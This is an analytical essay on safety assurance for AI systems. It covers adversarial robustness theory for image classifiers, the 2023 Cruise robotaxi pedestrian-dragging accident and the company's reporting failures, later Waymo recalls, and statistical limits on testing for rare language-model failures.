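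Some collections of images have gaps this wide. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The smallest distance between two training images of different kinds was 0.212, almost seven times the usual tolerance of 0.031. They also proved that with gaps like these, a classifier could be both robust and perfectly accurate. It would give each image the label of the nearest class, and an image altered by less than half the gap would still be nearest to its own class.

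Yang and colleagues concede that some dogs may look like cats, and that images of them may be too rare to appear in the collections. If one image in 10,000 is ambiguous, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A service that handled a million images a day would receive about a hundred ambiguous ones.

Developers can also create a gap by letting the model give no answer. Leino and colleagues do this by calculating a limit on how fast the score for each label can change with the input. Suppose "stop" scores 5, "speed limit" scores 3, and neither score can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. With a tolerance of 0.1, each score can change by at most 0.4, so "stop" stays ahead and the model answers "stop". With a tolerance of 0.3, each score can change by up to 1.2, which might reverse the order, so the model gives no answer.

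A small change to the image can still make the classifier give no answer instead of "stop", but no change within the tolerance can turn "stop" into "speed limit", which is the dangerous error. However, the model answers less often. With a large tolerance, Leino and colleagues' network gave a correct and provably robust answer for 63 per cent of test images of handwritten digits. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that can decline to answer can become more robust only by performing worse on ordinary inputs. A safety case would also have to explain what the car does when it gets no answer, since braking may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway.

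### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer's more general theorem doesn't require connected inputs or a measure of distance, so it also applies to language models, where two inputs might count as similar if they are synonymous. It also doesn't depend on a definition of trustworthiness. Hornischer assumes only that some behaviours are trustworthy and that four principles hold.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
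|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If a model robustly shows a behaviour, it shows that behaviour | If a sign keeps the label "stop" under every small change, the unchanged sign has that label |
| Robustness | If a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it does so robustly | No small sticker can remove the label "stop" |
| Countermodels | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, it is robustly absent on some input | An all-black image does not get the label "stop", and neither does any similar image |
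| Moore-closure | If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into it with a small change | No small sticker can make the model label a billboard "stop" |

Each principle looks reasonable, but together they imply what Hornischer calls triviality. If a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on one of the inputs similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all of them, so no boundary separates the inputs where it shows the behaviour from those where it doesn't.

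The proof reuses Fitch's paradox of knowability, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose people could, in principle, know every truth. Now suppose it rained on some prehistoric night and nobody ever knows this. Then "it rained that night and nobody knows it" is true, so someone could know it. But that person would know that it rained, which contradicts "nobody knows it". So if people could know every truth, they already know every truth, which is absurd.

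Hornischer replaces "someone knows" with "the model robustly shows" and "it is possible that" with "on some input". Suppose that the label "stop" is trustworthy, but that a small change would make the model give it to a billboard that does not now have it. The proof then has three steps:

1. By Moore-closure, "nobody can trick the model into the label" is trustworthy too, and it is false for the billboard.
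2. By the countermodels principle, there is some image for which it is robustly false.
3. For that image, the label is robustly absent, so no small change can produce it. But by factivity, somebody can trick the model into the label, so a small change can produce it.

This is a contradiction, so no such billboard exists. The robustness principle also excludes the opposite case, where a small change would remove the label, so no boundary is left on either side.

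### Three ways to define robustness

The result leaves developers with a choice between accepting triviality and giving up a principle. Hornischer compares three definitions of robustness.

| Definition | When a behaviour is robust at an input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | It occurs on all inputs within one fixed tolerance | All four principles hold, so trustworthy behaviour is trivial |
| Non-uniform | It occurs on all inputs within some tolerance, which may differ from input to input | Trustworthy behaviour need not be trivial, but the countermodels principle fails |
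| Probabilistic | It occurs with a high enough probability on similar inputs | Trustworthy behaviour need not be trivial if a principle fails (in Hornischer's example, countermodels) |

Hornischer considers uniform robustness too strong a requirement. It works when the classes form separate clusters, but in many tasks inputs that need different labels are within the tolerance of each other.

With non-uniform robustness, the margin can shrink towards the boundary. Suppose a model labels every number below 0.5 "stop". The margin is 0.1 at 0.4, 0.01 at 0.49 and 0.0001 at 0.4999, but it is never zero where the label occurs, so the label counts as robust. The only number at which somebody could trick the model into the label with an arbitrarily small change is 0.5. Because such a trick isn't possible at the numbers on either side, its possibility is not robustly true anywhere, and the countermodels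 principle fails.

Hornischer considers this definition too weak. A typical neural network calculates a score that changes continuously with the input. If the model labels an image "stop" whenever the score is above 0.9, an image with a score of 0.91 will keep its label under a small enough change. Almost any such classifier therefore counts as robust, even a badly trained one that a sticker can fool. Some of the margins may even be smaller than a computer can represent. Setting a minimum margin would bring back uniform robustness and its problems.

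Hornischer finds the probabilistic definition more promising. In a simple example with two images, A and B, the model labels only A "stop". A random disturbance leaves A unchanged three times in four and otherwise turns it into B, while a disturbance of B produces A or B with equal probability. If robustness requires a probability above two-thirds, the label is robust at A. At B, the label and its absence each have a probability of one-half, so neither is robust. The behaviour can be trustworthy even though it has a boundary. The countermodels principle fails because the label is not robustly absent on any image.

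Full factivity also fails under this definition, because a behaviour may occur on most inputs similar to a given one but not on that input. A weaker version of factivity that is enough for the theorem can still hold. An attacker could look for the inputs where the behaviour doesn't occur. If one random pattern in a million fools a classifier, scratches and dirt seldom will, but an attacker needs to find only one such pattern.

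Behaviours that are robust separately may also not be robust together, just as small doubts add up in a long safety case. Suppose a car detects a sign in three-quarters of similar situations, and "if the car detects the sign, it brakes" is true in three-quarters of them. Both are robust at a threshold of two-thirds, but the car may both detect the sign and brake in only half of the situations.

### What a safety case can require instead

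A regulator who wants to rule out close failures therefore has to restrict the operating range, let the margin vary, or allow failures below a stated probability.

Nuclear regulators restrict the range of floods they consider by asking for a margin above the design flood, not above every possible flood. Similarly, the developer of a sign reader could claim that labels are robust only for clear, well-lit photographs of standard signs. Something must then keep other images out. A monitor that does this is also a classifier with a boundary, so the developer should place that boundary where an error is harmless. If the sign reader is reliable for inputs up to 0.5 and the monitor is set to reject everything above 0.4, the sign reader is still reliable on inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 that the monitor accepts by mistake.

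If the margin varies, a good average doesn't rule out inputs very close to the boundary. In the example with a boundary at 0.5, the average margin across all inputs is 0.25, but 2 per cent of inputs are within 0.01 of the boundary. A regulator could set a minimum margin for the inputs where an error would be most dangerous. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which exempts inputs near the boundary. A reviewer would have to check how many real inputs exceed the threshold, since a developer could meet the requirement by setting the threshold so high that hardly any do.

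Existing classifiers are far from excluding close failures, even on ordinary test images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist adversarial inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28 per cent under a standard set of attacks with a tolerance of 8/255. An attacker could therefore overturn about one in five of its correct answers.

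The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so the robust model made about thirteen times as many errors on them. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images. A developer who expects few attacks could reasonably choose the ordinary model, unless errors from attacks are much more harmful than other errors. Yang and colleagues argue that better training could remove this trade-off, because images of different classes are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust.

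### Robust behaviour and knowledge

Hornischer compares a model's behaviour to belief and its trustworthy behaviour to knowledge, without claiming that the model has beliefs. In this analogy, robustness corresponds to epistemic safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. A well-trained classifier that labels a stop sign correctly, but that a sticker could fool, is like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Both answers are correct and have a reasonable basis, but a small change would have made either one wrong.

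The chain of inputs also resembles an argument by Williamson about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. Suppose that whenever this person feels cold, they can know it. Knowledge requires a reliable basis, so they must still feel cold a millisecond later, when their condition is almost the same. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon. Williamson infers that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it. Similarly, a model can label some images correctly even though nobody should rely on those labels. A safety case can accept this if the system relies only on labels for images that are far enough from a boundary.

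The analogy between epistemic safety and robustness is weak in one important respect. Epistemic safety requires a belief to be true in close possibilities, while robustness only requires behaviour to be the same. A stopped clock's reading is perfectly robust because it never changes, but this is a fault because the correct time does change.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced this kind of error in classifiers of handwritten digits. In one example, they changed only 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5, and robust models still labelled it 3. They also tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87 per cent of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They then altered images within that limit so that people would read a different digit. The guarantee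 held, but the model agreed with human readers on only 60 per cent of the images that an algorithm had altered and 12 per cent of those that people had altered by hand.

A better requirement would be that the model label every close input correctly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) likewise counts only robustness to the true label as relevant to reliability. But a developer would then need to know which small changes alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that is always consistent with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Williamson's version of epistemic safety has the same kind of circularity.

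Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how easily a change could happen to a road sign. A white sticker on a red sign changes some pixels by far more than the usual tolerance of 0.031, so a guarantee at that tolerance would not cover the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. A passing cloud could darken the whole picture by more than 0.031.

Robust models also draw category boundaries in different places from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which two robust classifiers confidently put in different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another. That figure partly reflects the design, because each person's choice had to match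 exactly one classifier in the pair. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to generate the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A reviewer with evidence that a model's labels are stable therefore still needs separate evidence that they are right.

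## The 2023 Cruise robotaxi accident and reasonably foreseeable events

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with its front bumper, but its software recorded a side impact. Because of this mistake, the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The company hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. A filing by Cruise (2024) contains both reports. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

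### The accident second by second

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
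|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it is now doing about 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 before | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan suggest a collision, but it does not consider that possibility |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
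| 0.25 before | The software commands the robotaxi to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, with her still underneath |

The robotaxi's response to a collision depended on where the impact was. After hitting a person head-on, it should have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it could pull over to the outermost lane. To locate an impact, the software looked up where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

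The map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for a better place to stop even though the robotaxi was already in that lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a fallback mode. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet.

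Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had not specified an adequate response to a person lying against the bumper. A rule that covers only broken parts, as the aircraft rule mostly does, would not have covered this accident.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise did not mention it in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. Staff played or tried to play a full video, which poor internet connections interrupted, and waited for questions. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless vehicles and accused the company of leaving out the dragging. Cruise then paused its whole driverless fleet and recalled the software in 950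 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned. Cruise also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but in November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is a reason to be cautious about any report that a company commissions on itself, including the parts of these two reports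 that favour Cruise.

### One crash or a type of crash

The day after the accident, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman quotes Cruise employees who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact.

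This is a fair description of that exact crash, since hardly anyone would predict that a car would throw a pedestrian over its roof and into the path of a robotaxi. But Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a broader defect, in which the vehicle might pull over after hitting any pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

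| Description of the failure | How rare it is | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi hits and drags her | Known to have happened once | An inattentive driver, a throw in one direction, a landing just ahead of the robotaxi and a misjudged impact |
| The robotaxi hits a person who is low on the ground, then pulls over | Once in 10–100 million miles, by Cruise's estimate | A person on the ground and a misjudged impact |
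| The robotaxi moves while a person is beneath it | Probably more often | A person beneath the car for any reason, and no effective check before it moves |
| The robotaxi injures somebody | Almost certain in a large fleet | Any of a great many things |

Cruise's vehicles had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so the accident was not extraordinary bad luck. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If robotaxis with the same defect did all that driving, they would have 30,000 to 300,000 such collisions a year.

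The description also affects how close a failure is. Any crash that fits a narrow description also fits a wider one, so the failure under the wider description is at least as probable and at least as close. Before the accident, a reviewer could reasonably have called the exact crash remote, since so many things had to coincide, but should have counted a robotaxi moving with somebody underneath as a close failure. People fall off bicycles and trip in front of cars, and once a person was under the bumper, little except a correct estimate of the point of impact kept the car still.

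A developer can make every failure look negligible by describing each one narrowly enough, much as an operator can keep a large risk below a de minimis threshold by dividing it into smaller ones. A very broad description, such as "the robotaxi injures somebody", is no better, because no developer can rule that out.

An event is defined at a useful breadth when it matches a precaution an engineer can take. "The robotaxi moves while a person is beneath it" does so for most of the cases it covers, because the developer can make the car stay still after a collision until a human has checked the scene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests this precaution. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a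 possible person, so Cruise could have programmed the car to stay still after hitting any such object, without the software needing to recognise the woman as a pedestrian.

A robotaxi that waits may block traffic or cause a second collision. Stationary robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco, and the city had criticised Cruise for it. Koopman thinks a brief wait is still justified, and this seems right when the delay is a minute or so and the alternative is to drive over someone. But the precaution does not cover every failure of this type. A child who crawls under a parked robotaxi to fetch a ball causes no collision, so the developer would also need a check before the car sets off.

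Regulators already require aircraft manufacturers to assume that a critical part fails, and nuclear designers to assume that the core melts. A robotaxi developer could likewise assume that a person is under the car, without working out how they got there, and show that the car stays still.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Vehicle standards require developers to consider reasonably foreseeable events, not every conceivable one. Negligence law also uses the idea of reasonable foreseeability. The international standard ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and the kind of hazard that Exponent found, in which a system works as designed but the design cannot handle a situation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case and lists many hazards for them to consider. Koopman and Widen (2024) want to revise how such standards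 define safety, partly because robotaxis can endanger people without crashing, for example by blocking a fire engine.

The United Nations has gone further by writing the idea into vehicle regulations. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises one of these regulations as requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to prevent harm that is both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A developer can therefore excuse a failure by showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it or that nobody could have prevented it.

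The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a Regulation under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation. The first is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months, so the earliest possible date is late January 2027.

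GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. They must also monitor their vehicles after release and report what they find. In a meeting record that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, a chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely on these duties more than on tests with a pass mark. An assessor will therefore often have to judge from the manufacturer's argument whether a failure was foreseeable. The monitoring will work only if companies report their accidents more fully than Cruise did.

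Whether an event is reasonably foreseeable depends on how it is described. Anyone who has thought about cars and pedestrians can foresee that a person will sometimes end up under a car. But any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, and Cruise's staff could truthfully say they had not foreseen this one. The criterion therefore has to apply to types of event if it is to exclude anything. Koopman adds that developers' own sense of what is reasonable should not override a methodical search for hazards. Developers have an interest in the answer, and they may dismiss an event as absurd when it is only unfamiliar.

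### The careful human driver as a benchmark

To decide whether a crash was preventable, engineers often ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided it. Exponent asked this about each stage of the accident. A driver typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it found that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking what had happened.

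Under the benchmark, the robotaxi is therefore excused for the collision but not for the dragging, a foreseeable type of event that any attentive driver would have prevented.

The first half of that verdict is less certain than the second. A driver at the quick end of the range would have been only 0.2 seconds late, and the calculation assumes this driver was going as fast as the robotaxi. The robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A driver who had obeyed would have been further back and moving more slowly when the Nissan hit the woman, and would have had a much better chance of stopping.

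Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a similar dispute over a crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off. By Koopman's standard, the main question is whether the vehicle was driving cautiously enough for the scene, rather than how fast it reacted. NHTSA had reason to ask this about Cruise too. Its notice describing the investigation mentions two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

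The human benchmark can also be too lenient, since computers can react faster than people. Exponent calculated that if the robotaxi had begun to brake when the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, it would not have touched her. No human could have reacted in time. Yet Exponent writes in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, more than two seconds earlier, which seems inconsistent with that calculation. Koopman complains that the report's standard of comparison keeps changing, from a superhuman machine to an ordinary driver to an immature machine that could not have been expected to do better. A safety case should fix its benchmark in advance. It could require the safer of what a careful driver would do and what the machine is physically able to do, although developers might reasonably object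 that the second standard gets stricter whenever they install a better sensor.

Companies often compare their crash rates with those of the average driver. Goodall (2021) observes that this average includes people who are drunk or distracted, so a vehicle that matches it performs somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one. The robotaxi company Waymo also uses a stricter benchmark, a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns against comparing new robotaxis on good, slow roads with a human population that includes inexperienced drivers in cars over twenty years old.

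### A good average and a rare failure

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that winning a fair comparison with human drivers is not enough for robotaxis. He calls a better average "table stakes", a condition for taking part. He expects the public to ask of each serious crash whether a human would have avoided it. He imagines robotaxis cutting yearly deaths from 40,000 to 40, with each of the 40 so horrific that people would suspect murder if a human had been driving. He doubts that the public would accept this, though he allows that one might argue for it.

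That is a prediction about public opinion, which can be wrong. Koopman and Widen instead hold that safety requires a vehicle to meet several criteria at once, and a lower overall risk is only one of them. The vehicle must also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. To see why the last condition matters, suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that robotaxis would kill 25 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40 per cent, but deaths among pedestrians, who gain least from the new taxis, would rise by 75 per cent.

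The opposing view is that deaths and injuries matter equally however they come about, so society should choose whatever causes the fewest. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a surgeon who compares autonomous vehicles to a drug that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving some patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a single year. In Koopman's thought experiment, rejecting robotaxis because their crashes were gruesome would lead to 39,960 more deaths a year, a choice that is very hard to defend to the people who would die.

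But while a good average safety record is a reason to use robotaxis rather than human drivers, it doesn't justify leaving a known defect in the robotaxis. If the defect is easy to fix, someone who cares only about total harm should want the fix as much as Koopman does, because the repaired fleet would kill and injure fewer people. The two views conflict only when the fix would delay or restrict the service.

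Suppose a large fleet prevents 120 deaths a year overall, but a rare defect in it causes two. Grounding the fleet for a month to repair the defect would lead to about ten deaths and prevent, on average, a sixth of one. To minimize total harm, the operator should repair the defect while the fleet keeps running. Koopman's criteria seem to forbid this if the defect amounts to negligent driving. The argument from total harm looks stronger here, provided the figure of 120 is reliable.

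Cruise had no such figure. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about 0.06 over the five million miles Cruise had driven. Even if Cruise's vehicles never killed anyone, grounding them for another five million miles would have led to about 0.06 more deaths. By Cruise's own later estimate, the defect would have caused 0.05 to 0.5 collisions with a risk of serious injury over the same distance. These numbers measure different harms and leave out the other injuries that human drivers cause, so they do not prove that grounding was right. But the fleet's record was far too short to establish its death rate, so Vogt could not use it to reject grounding.

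### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Later recalls suggest that types of failure can persist after attempts to fix them. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. It said every vehicle had been running the corrected software since 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

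In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis that might enter closed construction zones on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled 4,488 after its robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). A second recall on the same day covered robotaxis that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

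All of these situations are plausible. School buses stop every weekday, and road workers close lanes every night. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so a count of injuries would miss both. But a car that enters a closed lane has already passed the barrier that protects the workers, and whether it hits a worker depends mostly on where they are standing.

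California's DMV acted on this kind of reasoning days before the November recalls. It barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. By closing only the roads where the fault occurs, the DMV removed a close failure and kept most of whatever benefit the robotaxis bring. Someone who judges safety by total harm could still object that passengers will now make freeway journeys with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, but this objection would be much stronger against a ban on the whole service.

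## Language model failures too rare to appear in testing

Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses and into closed lanes after they had begun carrying passengers. Language models can also have failures that appear only in use, because a popular model answers far more queries than anyone can try before its release.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a hundred million, a probability of 10⁻⁸ per query. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in a million test queries is

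1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. If the model then answers a billion queries a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers every day. Most tests are much smaller than a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical size at hundreds to thousands.

### What a clean test shows

If a failure has probability p per query, and queries are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

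(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A million test queries without a failure rule out failure rates above three in a million, but that still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the limit to one in 100 million takes 300 million queries without a failure. A year of use at a billion queries a day is 365 billion queries. To show that less than one failure is expected in that year, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion test queries without a failure, three times the year's traffic. If each test query cost one cent to run and check, the test would cost 11 billion dollars.

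The rule assumes that the test queries are independent and come from the same mix as real ones. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 requests and generates 1,000 variants of each with a program. If the model's failures depend mostly on the request, the million queries provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones would, and the limit is closer to three in a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures could, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

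Testing can also miss failures that do occur. If the grading program always misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, no number of test queries will reveal it.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because their target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every 10¹⁰ hours. On average, running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

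Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. As programmers removed bugs from one experimental program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

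Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

The observer can therefore expect only a 50 per cent chance of another period without failure as long as the first. If we count queries instead of hours, a million without failure give a 50 per cent chance that the next million will have none, and a 0.1 per cent chance that the next billion will have none. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no other way of representing ignorance closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

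Engineers in other fields can test a structure under more stress than it is expected to face, as nuclear regulators do when they check a plant against a stronger earthquake. This is rarely possible with software, because its failures usually come from a particular combination of events, and no quantity measures how close an input is to causing one, as water height does for a flood.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a follow-up by the same two authors, denies that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the method of judging each result could be trusted.

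### Starting from justified confidence

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft software, because they have evidence besides test results. Engineers study the design and check the code, and may become, say, 95 per cent confident that the software contains no critical fault. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, considers every probability distribution that fits them, and uses the one least favourable to the system.

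Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did. Let x be the failure rate of a faulty system. After n clean queries, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − x)ⁿ).

The assessor looks for the failure rate x that makes further clean queries least likely. After a million clean tests, the chance of ten million more clean queries is lowest, at about 96 per cent, when x is about one in four million. A fault that rare would usually escape the tests and then usually appear in use. An observer with no prior knowledge would put the same chance at only 9 per cent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the rule that, with this much prior confidence, n clean hours make another 10n likely.

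Most of the 96 per cent comes from the prior confidence, which would give 95 per cent without any testing. If the assessor could justify only 50 per cent prior confidence, the same million tests would support a figure of about 60 per cent, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for the prior.

Bloomfield and Rushby want those reasons to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, its hazards, and how the design deals with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention other kinds of evidence, such as long successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process.

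A good track record supports only limited confidence in the next model. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A company whose last ten models had all met a reliability target could be 92 per cent confident that the next one would, and would need 18 successes to reach 95 per cent. Each success counts only if the model actually had the required failure rate, which is hard to establish. The new model would also have to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software systems.

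Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding of AI systems infeasible, because training produces the systems' behaviour and developers cannot follow their internal workings in detail. Language models also normally choose each word at random from a probability distribution that gives unlikely words some chance. An assessor can therefore seldom be confident that a dangerous answer is impossible, and would have to justify confidence that its probability is below some very small threshold.

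One solution is to make safety depend on a simpler part of the system, where confidence is easier to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a car's AI with conventional safety subsystems that engineers can verify and that can prevent accidents on their own. If a language model pays a company's invoices, an ordinary program can block every payment above £1,000, whatever the model does. But no simple program can tell whether a piece of medical advice is dangerous.

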